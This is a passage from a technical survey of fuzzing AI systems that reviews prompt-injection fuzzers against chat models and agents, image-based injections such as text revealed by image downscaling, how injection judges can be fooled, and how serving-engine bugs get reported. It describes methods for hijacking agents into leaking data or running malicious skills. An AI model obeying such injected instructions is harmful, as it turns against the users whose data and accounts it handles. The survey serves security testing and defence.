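PromptFuzz improved greatly on its seed prompts. The table shows what share of 150 defences each method's best single prompt beat. Yu and colleagues adapted GPTFuzz, an older jailbreak fuzzer, and gave it the same budget as PromptFuzz.

| | Extracting the access code | Forcing out the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Best human-written seed | 20.7% | 18.0% |
| Adapted GPTFuzz | 35.3% | 52.7% |
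| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 75.3% |

Together, the 80 seeds had already beaten 75% of the defences for the first goal and 80% for the second, so much of the improvement came from combining the seeds' separate successes in one prompt. But the fuzzer also found new weaknesses. In a separate run on the defences that had resisted every seed, it beat 68% of them for the first goal and 97% for the second.

Yu and colleagues then entered ten of their prompts in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's defences. Within two hours they ranked seventh among more than 4,000 accounts. Their success rate on the leaderboard was 14.1%, higher than eight of the other nine players in the top ten but far below the benchmark results. The players' defences may have been harder to break, and the prompts had not been tried against them before.

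AgentVigil's main results look similar at first. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it hijacked agents running on o3-mini in 71% of cases. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents, it reached 70% with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues describe this as nearly double the success of the benchmarks' own prompts. Most of the first increase came before any fuzzing:

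| | Benchmark's own prompts | AgentVigil's starting templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini on AgentDojo | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-4o on VWA-adv | 36% | 54% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, better templates added 25 percentage points and the search added eight. Their contributions on VWA-adv are less certain because the paper's tables give a lower final result, 60%. That figure may cover only the five best prompts, which the researchers selected for further tests. If 60% is the right figure to compare, the search added six points there.

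The prompts transferred well to new tasks but poorly to some other models. On AgentDojo tasks that the fuzzer had not used, the five best prompts hijacked o3-mini 65% of the time. Their success rate was 19% against GPT-4o, compared with 25% for the benchmark's own prompts, and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester who changes the model behind an endpoint therefore needs to rerun the search.

The in-browser fuzzer has no comparable results. Its abstract claims that even the best AI browsers and extensions failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round of rewriting, but Cohen calls these figures a projection in the body of the paper, and the table names no product. The paper also reports 5, 8 and 15 successful attacks per 100 pages for three generating models, but labels them illustrative, and the target was Cohen's own simulated assistant. The paper is useful as a description of a test harness,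 but it provides almost no evidence of how vulnerable any real browser is.

### Richer feedback in 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, reran AgentVigil on four newer models and compared it with their own method. These are the success rates on 510 AgentDojo cases:

| Model | Benchmark's own prompts | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% |
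| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% |

AgentVigil's advantage over the benchmark's prompts shrank from 33 points in 2025 to between three and seven in the rerun. The rerun used different models and may not match the original exactly, so this does not prove that the method has stopped working. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, AgentVigil raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 3% to 92%. It had far more room for improvement there because the benchmark's own prompts almost never worked. How many times a fuzzer multiplies the success rate therefore depends heavily on how good the starting prompts were.

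IterInject labels each failed injection by whether the agent ignored it, noticed and refused it, or carried out part of it. A model then rewrites the injection using this label, a short explanation and the history of earlier attempts. Chen and her colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3.5-27B, with InjecAgent goals that involve a directly harmful action. The raw instruction never worked. Rewriting it repeatedly gave an 18% success rate, a good template without rewriting gave 24%, and the two together gave 67%. Adding the full history raised the rate only to 69% on these goals, but from 34% to 60% on attacks that had to find private data and then send it somewhere. The larger gain makes sense because in a two-step attack the history shows which step has already worked.

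*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a greybox fuzzer that records which tools the agent calls, with what arguments and in what order. If an injection fails but causes a new sequence of calls, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. In the flour example, it would keep an email that made the assistant open its price list for the first time.

VeriGrey also ties each injection to the user's task, so that the attacker's goal looks like a necessary step in it. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, it achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals at least once, against 37.7% for a blackbox fuzzer. Without the tool-call feedback the figure fell to 59.6%, and without the link to the user's task it fell to 44.0%. Feedback mattered most for hard goals, which usually take several steps. Without it, the success rate on those fell from 43% to 22%.

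Zhang and colleagues modelled the blackbox fuzzer in this comparison on AgentVigil, whose code they could not obtain. Their fuzzer kept every rewrite as a seed and had no tree search, so the result does not show that VeriGrey beats AgentVigil itself. A defender, who knows the user's task, can also write the link to it more easily than an outside attacker, who would have to guess the task.

Both groups also tested real agents. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals against Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, while the blackbox fuzzer achieved six. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can install add-ons, called skills, from a public site. The researchers started with ten malicious skills, only one of which worked in its original form. After they were rewritten, with at most 20 runs per skill, all ten worked with Kimi-K2.5 as the assistant's model, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

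IterInject fully achieved five of nine goals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with one for the raw instructions. But Chen and colleagues ran Claude Code with a MiniMax model and automatic approval of every action, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would work against Claude models or users who read each permission request.

Two other systems change the loop. *LoginTrap* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who doesn't know the user's task tries to make a web agent click a forged login link. An evaluator scores each candidate text and guides the rewriting, and the researchers then test the accepted texts on real agents. This reduces the number of agent runs needed, but only if the evaluator's scores predict how the agents behave. *PI-Hunter* (2026) varies the user's requests instead of the injected text. It assumes that somebody has already hidden injections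 in the agent's surroundings, and it keeps changing the requests until the agent comes across them and misbehaves.

### Scanners and fixed lists of probes

A developer who wants to test an endpoint quickly will probably use an existing scanner. Three well-known open-source scanners are garak (from NVIDIA), PyRIT (from Microsoft), and promptfoo. All three can send ordinary chat requests to an endpoint and examine the replies, but they select the requests differently.

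garak comes with a library of probes, each a set of prompts aimed at one weakness. Some of its injection probes ask the model to translate or summarise a document that contains a hidden instruction. Programs called detectors then search the replies for signs that the model obeyed. PyRIT is closer to a construction kit. The tester chooses the prompts, the ways of converting them (such as translation or encoding) and the method of scoring. promptfoo can write test cases to fit a description of the developer's application, and developers can run it automatically whenever they change the application.

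With a fixed list, every run sends the same prompts, so the developer knows the cost in advance and can compare this month's model with last month's. A guided search tries different prompts each time, so a fall in its success rate might be due to an improved model or just to chance.

A fixed list of prompts can make a model look safer than it is, especially if the developer has trained the model on similar attacks. Yu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to resist injections. The best of the human-written seeds then beat fewer than 5% of the defences, but PromptFuzz found prompts that together beat more than 40%.

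Scanners and fuzzers overlap. PyRIT and promptfoo can have an attacking model read each reply and write the next attempt, and garak has a probe that works this way. It makes sense to run a fixed list of prompts after every change and a longer search before a release, then add any successful prompts from the search to the list.

The choice of endpoint matters as much as the choice of tool. Suppose a bakery uses an assistant that reads emails and can order flour. A scanner that pastes a hostile email into a chat message tests only how the model responds to that text. To test how the application fetches and labels emails, and whether the assistant needs permission to order flour, the tester has to send a real email to a test account and let the whole application process it.

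### Deciding whether an injection worked

The simplest oracle searches the reply for a planted marker, such as a secret string or an agreed phrase. PromptFuzz used this method for both of its goals. The search is fast and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it misses a secret that the model translates or spells out with spaces between the letters. It also raises a false alarm if the model quotes "Access Granted" while refusing to write it.

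If the target is an agent, the tester can check what it did. AgentDojo examines the simulated world after each run, for example to see whether an email reached the attacker. This is better than searching the agent's calls for the name of the email tool, because the agent may have sent a harmless message or the call may have failed.

An assistant might click a planted link even without a hidden instruction. Cohen claims that the in-browser fuzzer has no false positives because it counts an attack only when the assistant clicks the link, but also mentions simple assistants that clicked anything labelled as a button. To check whether the instruction caused the click, the tester can run the same page with the instruction removed and see whether the assistant still clicks.

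Checking actions also misses harm that consists only of words, such as a page summary that repeats an attacker's lie, and it can hide how close an attack came to succeeding. In one of VeriGrey's tests, Gemini CLI twice accepted an instruction to copy private login keys but failed to carry it out, and a later attempt succeeded. A strict oracle records the first two attempts as failed attacks, even though the injection had already diverted the model from the user's task.

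The third option is to have another model judge the conversation. A judge can recognise a translated secret or a misleading summary, and it can give partial credit. When successful injections are rare, however, its false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose an injection succeeds in 1% of 10,000 trials, and the judge recognises 95% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. It will flag 95 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so about two-thirds of the reported injections will be false alarms.

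A guided search makes the judge's errors more of a problem because it keeps and rewrites whatever scores well. Over many rounds, it may get better at fooling the judge instead of the target. The judge also takes the attacker's text as input and may follow instructions in it. Yu and colleagues found one prompt that evaded a commercial injection detector and made the language model behind it output "Access Granted".

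A judge can still guide the search despite these problems, but a person or a test of what the agent actually did should confirm its verdicts before anyone counts them as findings. The tester should also read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed, since nobody would otherwise notice its misses.

### How many trials a result needs

Because replies vary, the same injection can fail on one trial and succeed on another. An injection that succeeds in 2% of trials has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 trials (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Reporting only that it worked would hide the low success rate, so a report should give the number of successes and the number of trials. A vendor who tries to reproduce the result needs both.

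VeriGrey's headline figure of 70.7% is the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once, so it doesn't mean that a typical injection worked seven times out of ten. Each user task had a budget of 100 runs for an average of 8.7 goals, or roughly 11 runs per goal. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the fuzzer would still achieve about 69% of the goals. The real attempts were neither independent nor equally good, so this calculation is only an illustration.

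IterInject tries again after each failure and stops at the first success, while the benchmark's prompts apparently get a single attempt, so some of its lead on AgentDojo could come from the extra attempts alone. Sending the benchmark's prompts the same number of times would show how much. Extra attempts are much less likely to explain the harmful actions in InjecAgent, where the raw instruction failed in all 120 cases with Qwen3.5-27B.

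An injection that fails in every trial may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is 3%, the probability that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 100 straight failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes. Such low rates matter if an attacker can send the same email to 100,000 people. The limit also applies only to the injection tested, and a rewritten one may succeed more often.

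Searching creates a further error, because the tester picks winners from a large number of candidates. Suppose that a fuzzer makes 500 variants, that each truly succeeds 10% of the time, and that each gets five trials. The probability that a given variant succeeds at least three times is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Of the 500 variants, about four (4.3 on average) will appear to work at least 60% of the time, although they are no better than the other 496. If the tester reports their scores from the search, the reported success rate will be six times too high.

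The remedy is to test the winners again and ignore their earlier scores. If one of the 500 variants really succeeds 60% of the time and is among the winners with the four lucky ones, it will succeed about 12 times on average in 20 fresh trials, while each lucky variant will succeed about twice. The retest takes 100 trials, compared with the 2,500 that the search used.

Luck probably raised the scores of PromptFuzz's best prompts, since the researchers chose them from many candidates and reported their scores on the same 150 defences. With that many defences, luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 21% to 65%, but the 65% may be several points too high. AgentVigil has a better design because it also tested its prompts on tasks that weren't used for fuzzing. Its five best prompts fell from 71% on the fuzzing tasks to 65% on the new ones, but the benchmark's own prompts also fell, from 38% to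 34%, so the new tasks may have been harder.

Both percentages count a task as hijacked if any of the five prompts worked. An attacker who can plant only one email would succeed less often. To estimate that attacker's success rate, the tester has to choose one prompt before the fresh trials begin and report only that prompt's result.

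## Searching for prompt injections in images

An attacker can put an instruction in an image by writing it in plain letters, changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, or hiding text that appears only after the server shrinks the image. Unlike the files that crash decoders, these images are valid, and the failure appears in the model's reply.

### What a tester can change

Visible text is the easiest kind of image injection to test, and the tester only needs to be able to send images. The tester can vary the text's size, position, contrast and wording, and can take the wording from a text fuzzer. Testing every combination of five sizes, four positions, three contrast levels and three wordings takes 180 images, but 20 are enough to include every pair of values from different variables. The text survives resizing and compression as long as the letters stay legible, which depends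 on their size after preprocessing. If the server shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, letters 20 pixels high become 5 pixels high.

Small pixel changes contain no readable text. A program computes them from the model's gradients, which measure how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen reply. This requires the model's weights. A tester without the weights can compute the changes on a similar open model, called a surrogate, but they may not work on the target. Researchers usually limit how much each colour value can change. Values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8. These changes are often fragile because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and JPEG compression discards fine detail.

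A tester doesn't need the model's weights to hide text that appears only after preprocessing, but has to know or guess how the system shrinks images. Some hidden text appears only with one resizing method, while text made from coarse patterns of light and dark can also survive compression and blurring.

### Faint text against pixel changes

In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) first tested which models would follow instructions written in an image. The test used a photograph of a tiger with clearly legible text. In one version, the instruction was to say hello instead of describing the image. In a harder version, it was to act as if the tiger were a cat.

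All the models could read the text when asked, but PaliGemma, MiniGPT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL and LLaVA models with up to 32 billion parameters obeyed neither instruction. LLaVA-Next-72B and Qwen-VL-Max obeyed the easier one, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed both. Zhu's explanation that larger models follow instructions better is plausible, but the models also differ in their training, and the test used only one photograph. Asking the models what the text said is worth copying, because it distinguishes a model that cannot read an instruction from one that reads it and ignores it.

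The main experiment used 500 photographs of cats and dogs. LLaVA-Next-72B had to choose each animal's breed from four options, and it was right 91.0% of the time without an attack. Zhu then chose one of the three wrong breeds as the target and added faint text telling the model to name it. An algorithm placed the text where it would be easiest to read within the pixel limit.

For comparison, Zhu tried two kinds of pixel change. One came from a surrogate, a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters. The other made the picture's embeddings resemble those of the target breed, using an image encoder that both models share. The table shows how often the model named the target breed, with the best result for each type of attack:

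| Limit per colour value | Faint text | Pixel changes to the original picture | Pixel changes after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

A client of an endpoint cannot change an image after the server has preprocessed it, so the third column is the realistic comparison. The attacks in that column had almost no effect. Without an attack, the model answered wrongly 9% of the time. If those errors were spread evenly over three wrong breeds, it would have named the target breed about 3% of the time.

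At the middle limit, using four copies of the text raised the success rate from 48.6% to 65.4%, but eight copies did no better.

The experiment does not show that pixel changes are weak in general. Zhu avoided computing them directly on the 72-billion-parameter model because of the processing required, and a direct attack might have done much better. The task also made every attack easier, since the target was one of four answers already in the question.

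At the largest limit, the surrogate's pixel changes made the model answer wrongly 46.2% of the time when Zhu applied them after preprocessing, but the model named the target breed in only 9.4% of cases. An attack can therefore look fairly successful or almost useless, depending on whether the tester counts every wrong answer or only the targeted one.

### Disturbing a reply and controlling it

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) distinguish between influence, where altering an image's pixels disturbs the model's reply, and injection, where it makes the model give the reply the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a price list and a customer asks the model what a rye loaf costs. Describing a collage of random words would be influence, while answering "pear" would be injection if the attacker had chosen that word. Liu and Lao argue that the success rates of 60–80% in earlier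 research on pixel attacks mix the two.

The paper's own attack has two stages. The first computes an image that pushes a group of two, three or four open VLMs towards producing a chosen phrase, whichever of 60 harmless questions the user asks. This image looks nothing like a photograph. In the second stage, an existing neural network called AnyAttack turns the image into faint noise (within a limit of 16/255) that can be added to any picture.

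Liu and Lao chose seven phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election. Using each phrase with three groups of models gave 21 first-stage images. They added the noise from each image to seven pictures, making 147 altered pictures, and asked 15 questions about each one. For every question, they compared the model's replies to the altered and original pictures, which produced 6,615 pairs of replies.

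They scored influence and injection separately. For influence, a program measured how similar the two texts were, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the answer had changed slightly, substantially or completely. For injection, the same judge looked for the attacker's content in the new reply:

- A confirmed injection contains the target phrase, or nearly the same words.
- A partial injection contains something of the same kind, such as "account number" when the target was "card number".
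- A weak injection contains only a fragment of the theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was the claim about an election.

| Result | Share of the 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| Text of the reply changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| Judge found a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| Any injection, including weak | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Partial or confirmed injection | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
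| Confirmed injection | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The attack disturbed replies about 88 times as often as it introduced anything related to the target. In one of the two confirmed cases, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked for all the text in a screenshot of a code editor. It described what looked like a web browser and gave the attacker's web address.

#### How far the result reaches

Under the stricter measure, this attack's success rate is below 1%. Liu and Lao did not rescore the earlier attacks, so their rates of 60–80% might not fall as far. Many of the earlier papers measured jailbreaks, in which any harmful reply counts as a success. Others aimed for particular outputs. One of these, which Liu and Lao cite, reports success rates of at least 80% against LLaVA for attacks that included controlling the output.

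Their second stage may also explain part of the low rate. AnyAttack's network learned to produce disruptive noise, not to preserve exact words, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that it erases much of the detail. Showing the first-stage images directly to the models would reveal how much the lost detail matters. They suggest this test for one model, BLIP-2, but did not run it.

BLIP-2 also distorts the totals. It accounts for a third of the pairs, and its replies never changed because, according to an appendix, it repeated the question for both the original and the altered pictures. Its replies therefore reveal very little about its resistance to attack, although the paper's main text presents them as possible evidence of a robust design. Without BLIP-2, almost every reply changed, and the share with any injection rises to 50 out of 4,410, or 1.1%. The ratio between these two shares stays the same.

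The figure for changed text probably overstates the attack's influence. A tiny change to a picture can alter one early word of the reply, which then changes the rest. Random noise of the same strength might also change many replies, but the paper reports no such control. A tester who measures influence should include a random-noise control.

The judge, DeepSeek, could also have missed some injections. The paper checked its labels against those of another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it describes as a "human" labeller. The two models agreed fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In that check, DeepSeek missed two of three partial injections and two of six weak ones. Even if it had missed two-thirds of all injections, the true rate would be only about 2.3%.

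Liu and Lao conclude that injections cluster on screenshots and documents, whose contents already resemble web addresses or account details, but the totals give little support for this. Injections appeared in 0.77% of pairs for the four screenshots and documents and in 0.74% for the three ordinary photographs. A scanned bill and the code editor had the highest rates, while a screenshot of a chat had no injections.

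All four models were small, with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The researchers also uploaded one successful picture to GPT-4o by hand. GPT-4o detected the distortion, read the code correctly and did not give the web address. The researchers ran this test only once and did not keep the transcript.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many services shrink large images before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, explains how an attacker can use this step to hide an instruction from the user.

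To shrink a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, the software replaces each block of 16 pixels with one. Common methods give some of the old pixels more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can adjust the pixels with the most weight so that the large picture looks harmless but the small one contains legible text. Researchers had already used this trick against older image classifiers, which accepted only one picture size, before Trail of Bits used it for prompt injection.

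Resizing methods differ, and so do the libraries that implement them, so the attacker has to find out which one a service uses. The researchers did this by sending test images with patterns such as checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, which each method distorts differently. They then chose a prepared attack to match. They also released Anamorpher, a tool that creates attack images for three common resizing methods.

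Trail of Bits reports successful attacks on these products:

- Gemini CLI
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, and the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The agent used Zapier, a service that connects applications, with a configuration that approved every tool call without asking. The company published no success rates or numbers of attempts, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible in these products in 2025, but not how reliable it was.

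The company first recommends that services stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. If a service must change a picture, it should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. Switching to a less vulnerable resizing method is a poor defence because attackers can adapt to it too. In the company's view, the strongest remedy is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can cause a sensitive tool call. A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and usually nobody is watching when an agent collects pictures from web pages.

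The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a later talk at Black Hat Europe (2025), extends the idea to changes in audio and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

#### How often the hidden text gets through

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built GRIEF, report the missing success rates in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, though for a different way of hiding text. They used an image generator to blend instructions into detailed scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. An attack succeeded if the model reported the text after the image was shrunk but not at 512 by 512 pixels.

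At 64 by 64 pixels, the success rate averaged 58.75% over 300 pictures and four commercial models. It ranged from 54% for Gemini-3-Flash to 63% for a Qwen3.5 model, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. The average fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

Few services would shrink a picture to 64 pixels, but the amount of shrinking may matter more than the final size. Going from 4,096 to 512 pixels reduces the width by a factor of eight, just as going from 512 to 64 does. The researchers tested only pictures that started at 512 pixels, so their results do not contradict those of Trail of Bits.

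Success here means only that the model reported the text. When the team put the pictures on web pages and let agents browse them, few agents acted on the instructions. The Gemini-3-Flash agent noticed the hidden text in 68% of cases but took a related action in 12 of 300 (4%), compared with 7 in the baseline. The GPT-4o agent took a related action in 11 cases, compared with 5 in the baseline. A tester who counts every readable hidden text as a hijacking would greatly overestimate the number of hijacked agents.

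Ordinary image processing did not remove the text. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67–69% after JPEG compression, blurring or other filters. Text hidden by adjusting individual pixels for one resizing method would probably be more fragile.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector called ScaleGuard, which reads each picture at several sizes and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the smaller versions. It reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean pictures. A fuzzer could use the same comparison as an oracle, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the hidden text.

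#### A search guided by the model's replies

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes a method that is closer to a fuzzing loop and doesn't need the model's weights. It adds random noise to a large picture, sends the result to Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses the reply to score the attempt. The score rises if the attack succeeds and falls if the picture looks very different from the original. In one version, the program changes the noise and keeps the change only if the score improves. In the other, a genetic algorithm combines the noise from two earlier attempts and adds a random mutation.

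The reported success rates, 87% for the first version and 91% for the second, are poor evidence that such a search can plant instructions. The abstract gives a different overall figure, 84.5%, and the tests used only one model and 20 pictures. The paper also never shows that the model carried out a particular instruction. The rate of "unintended" answers is identical to the success rate, so the paper may be counting what Liu and Lao would call influence. The figures for the first version are also inconsistent, because it averaged 23.4 rounds but only 12.5 calls to the model per trial, and every round requires at least one call.

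### A fuzzer that looks for wrong answers

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses "fuzzing" to mean searching for questions that a VLM answers wrongly. The search involves no attacker and no hidden instruction, so a high score is not evidence of prompt injection. Only one of the system's eight techniques changes the picture, for example by flipping it or adding slight noise. The other seven rephrase the question, add a negation or a misleading assumption, or combine several conditions.

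A smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes the questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B is the target. Training works as follows:

1. The question writer first learns from examples covering 24 skills, such as counting and judging distance, and the eight techniques.
2. For one photograph and one skill, it writes several questions, and the target answers them.
3. A judge gives each question 1 if the answer was wrong, 0 if it was right and −1 if nobody could answer the question from the picture. GPT-4o judges each answer five times, and a person decides if its verdicts disagree too much or it reports low confidence.
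4. The system pairs a question that scored highest, *q*⁺, with one that scored lowest, *q*⁻, and trains the writer to prefer the first.
5. The improved writer produces new questions, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on pairs of better and worse outputs. Training increases this quantity:

Δ = [log π(*q*⁺) − log π(*q*⁻)] − [log π₀(*q*⁺) − log π₀(*q*⁻)]

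Here π is the probability the current writer assigns to a question, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. Suppose the original writer was half as likely to produce *q*⁺ as *q*⁻, and the trained one is equally likely to produce either. Then Δ is 0 − log ½, or about 0.69. An additional penalty discourages large departures from the writer's original behaviour.

After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. The target tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, miscount groups of more than five objects and do poorly on questions about hypothetical additions. A model with these weaknesses might count four loaves correctly but fail when asked how many there would be if a baker added 20.

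The questions also caused errors in other models, to varying degrees:

| Model | Wrong answers to the generated questions |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.55% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 30.42% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.22% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 21.29% |
| GPT-4o | 16.14% |

People answered all the questions correctly. Xu and colleagues write that these models were more accurate on questions from simpler generators, but their table omits those figures, so the size of the drop is unknown. The paper also gives two error rates for GPT-4o, 16.14% and, in another table, 34.47%. The higher figure matches the error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so that table may name the wrong model.

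More training did not always help. The target's error rate kept rising, but other models' error rates peaked around the fourth round and sometimes fell afterwards. Zhao, Ji and their co-authors had a similar problem with their image generator, which they retrained on pictures that had worked against a surrogate. A fourth round reduced its success rate against Claude from about 58% to 39%. In both cases the search probably adapted too closely to the one model that guided it, so a tester should also measure success on other models and stop when it no longer improves.

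### How much of this is fuzzing

The studies match the fuzzing loop to different degrees:

| Work | How it produces inputs | What guides the search | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | a fixed set of text sizes and numbers of copies | nothing | the model names the target breed |
| Liu and Lao | gradients, then a network that makes noise | open surrogate models | the target content appears in the reply |
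| Trail of Bits | calculation for a known resizing method | test patterns | a demonstration works |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues | an image generator retrained on its successes | replies from a surrogate | the model reads the text only after shrinking |
| Zeeshan and Satti | random noise, changed repeatedly | replies from the target | unclear |
| Xu and colleagues | a trained question writer | answers from the target | the answer is wrong |

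Zeeshan and Satti's method is the only image attack in the table that uses the target's replies to mutate an image, and its results are the least reliable. Xu and colleagues use a proper fuzzing loop but do not look for injections. Zhu and Trail of Bits provide the clearest evidence that images can carry instructions, but neither used guided fuzzing.

Visible text seems the best type of injection for a real fuzzer to use because it requires no access to model weights, it survives ordinary preprocessing, and the tester can check whether the model followed the instruction. Zhao and colleagues cite one such attack, AgentTypo (2025), which adapts visible text to black-box agents.

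A fuzzer could also vary a request's text and image together. In *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) produced more than 30,000 test cases by combining written attack templates with slight changes to 5,000 medical images. These changes included noise, patterns and data hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. But the files were valid, and the tests came from fixed templates. None of the studies in this section searches malformed media and injected instructions together.

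Such a search might find flaws that crash detection and prompt-injection testing would each miss alone. A damaged or ambiguous file could look harmless in the user's image viewer but show an instruction when the serving engine decodes it. A crash detector would record a pass, and a prompt-injection tool that starts from ordinary pictures would never create the file. Trail of Bits suggests future work on a related idea, polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format.

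A tester could look for these files the same way as for addresses that two parsers read differently. The fuzzer would decode each generated file with both the viewer's library and the engine's, compare the resulting pictures, and send the model only the files whose pictures differ noticeably. Decoding and comparing need no GPU, so the fuzzer could process thousands of files for every one that reaches the endpoint. The oracle would then have to check that the server still works and that the model has not obeyed the text in the image.

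## Reporting and patching flaws in the serving software

A fuzzing run on a serving engine produces a folder of requests that caused failures. Someone then has to work out which failures are separate bugs, report them to the engine's developers without alerting attackers, and wait for a patched release that operators can install.

### From a failing request to a report

The tester starts by minimizing the input. Hypothesis does this automatically for a single JSON request, but failures that depend on timing require repeated replays. If a bug appears in half of all replays, one clean replay after removing part of the input proves very little. Ten clean replays in a row would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tries, so the tester can then conclude that the removed part mattered.

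Removing duplicates is harder because inputs that look different can share a cause. In May 2025, a client could crash vLLM with an invalid JSON schema (GitLab's *CVE-2025-48942*, 2025) or an invalid regular expression (OSV's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j*, 2025). Each has its own CVE, but both link to the same code change as the fix. A tester who suspects a common cause should report both inputs together, since a developer who sees only one may repair only that path. Projects can also publish duplicates by mistake. vLLM published another advisory on the same day, and GitLab's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025) now contains little more than a note that it duplicates an existing one.

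The tester also has to reproduce the failure on a version that the developers still support. Tokarev and Itach, researchers at the security company Cyera, reported flaws in llama.cpp's sample code for Android on 7 January 2026, three weeks after a rewrite had replaced that code. The project closed the reports the same day. Tokarev and Itach argue in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (2026) that the new code still lacks some necessary locks. A report that demonstrated the problem in the new code would have been harder to close.

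A good report gives the engine's version, the model, the start-up options, the smallest failing input and the result. It should also explain what an attacker needs, such as a valid API key or a feature the operator has to turn on, because severity depends heavily on this.

### How vLLM handles a report

GitHub, which hosts vLLM's code, lets a reporter send a draft advisory privately to a project's maintainers. vLLM takes its reports this way. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* names four people who handle them and describes the process:

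1. The team assesses the report and discusses it with the reporter.
2. The team and the maintainers develop a fix.
3. Together with the reporter, they prepare an advisory that describes the flaw and its impact.
4. The maintainers publish the fix and a release that contains it.
5. The team publishes the advisory and adds a reference to the release notes.

Once the fix is public, anyone can read it and work out what it repairs, so the vLLM maintainers try to keep the time between the last two steps short.

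Some organizations get an earlier warning. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that distributors of open-source operating systems could apply for private notice. By April 2026, companies that ship or use vLLM, such as those with a large internal deployment, were also eligible under vLLM's *Security Policy*. Recipients typically get notice a few days before the release, and vLLM can remove a company that publishes details early. The notice gives large operators time to prepare, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

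The policy sorts flaws into four classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Usual CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | a remote attacker takes over the server without any privileges | 9.0 or more |
| High | an attacker runs code, but only in certain deployments or with some trusted access | 7.0–8.9 |
| Moderate | denial of service or partial disruption | 4.0–6.9 |
| Low | minor leaks, side channels and flaws that nobody can readily exploit | often below 4.0 |

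### One crash, many customers

Most vLLM flaws that a fuzzer would find are crashes, which the policy normally rates as moderate. Moderate flaws can still cause serious outages. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* (2026) describes one that let an attacker without credentials take down a production server with a single HTTP request.

Customers share the engine, so they all lose their unfinished replies when it stops. In a recent example from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, errors in three kinds of structured-output request shut down the engine core, when vLLM should have rejected only the faulty request. Restarting requires reloading the model's weights, which can take minutes for a large model, and the attacker can send the same request as soon as the server is back.

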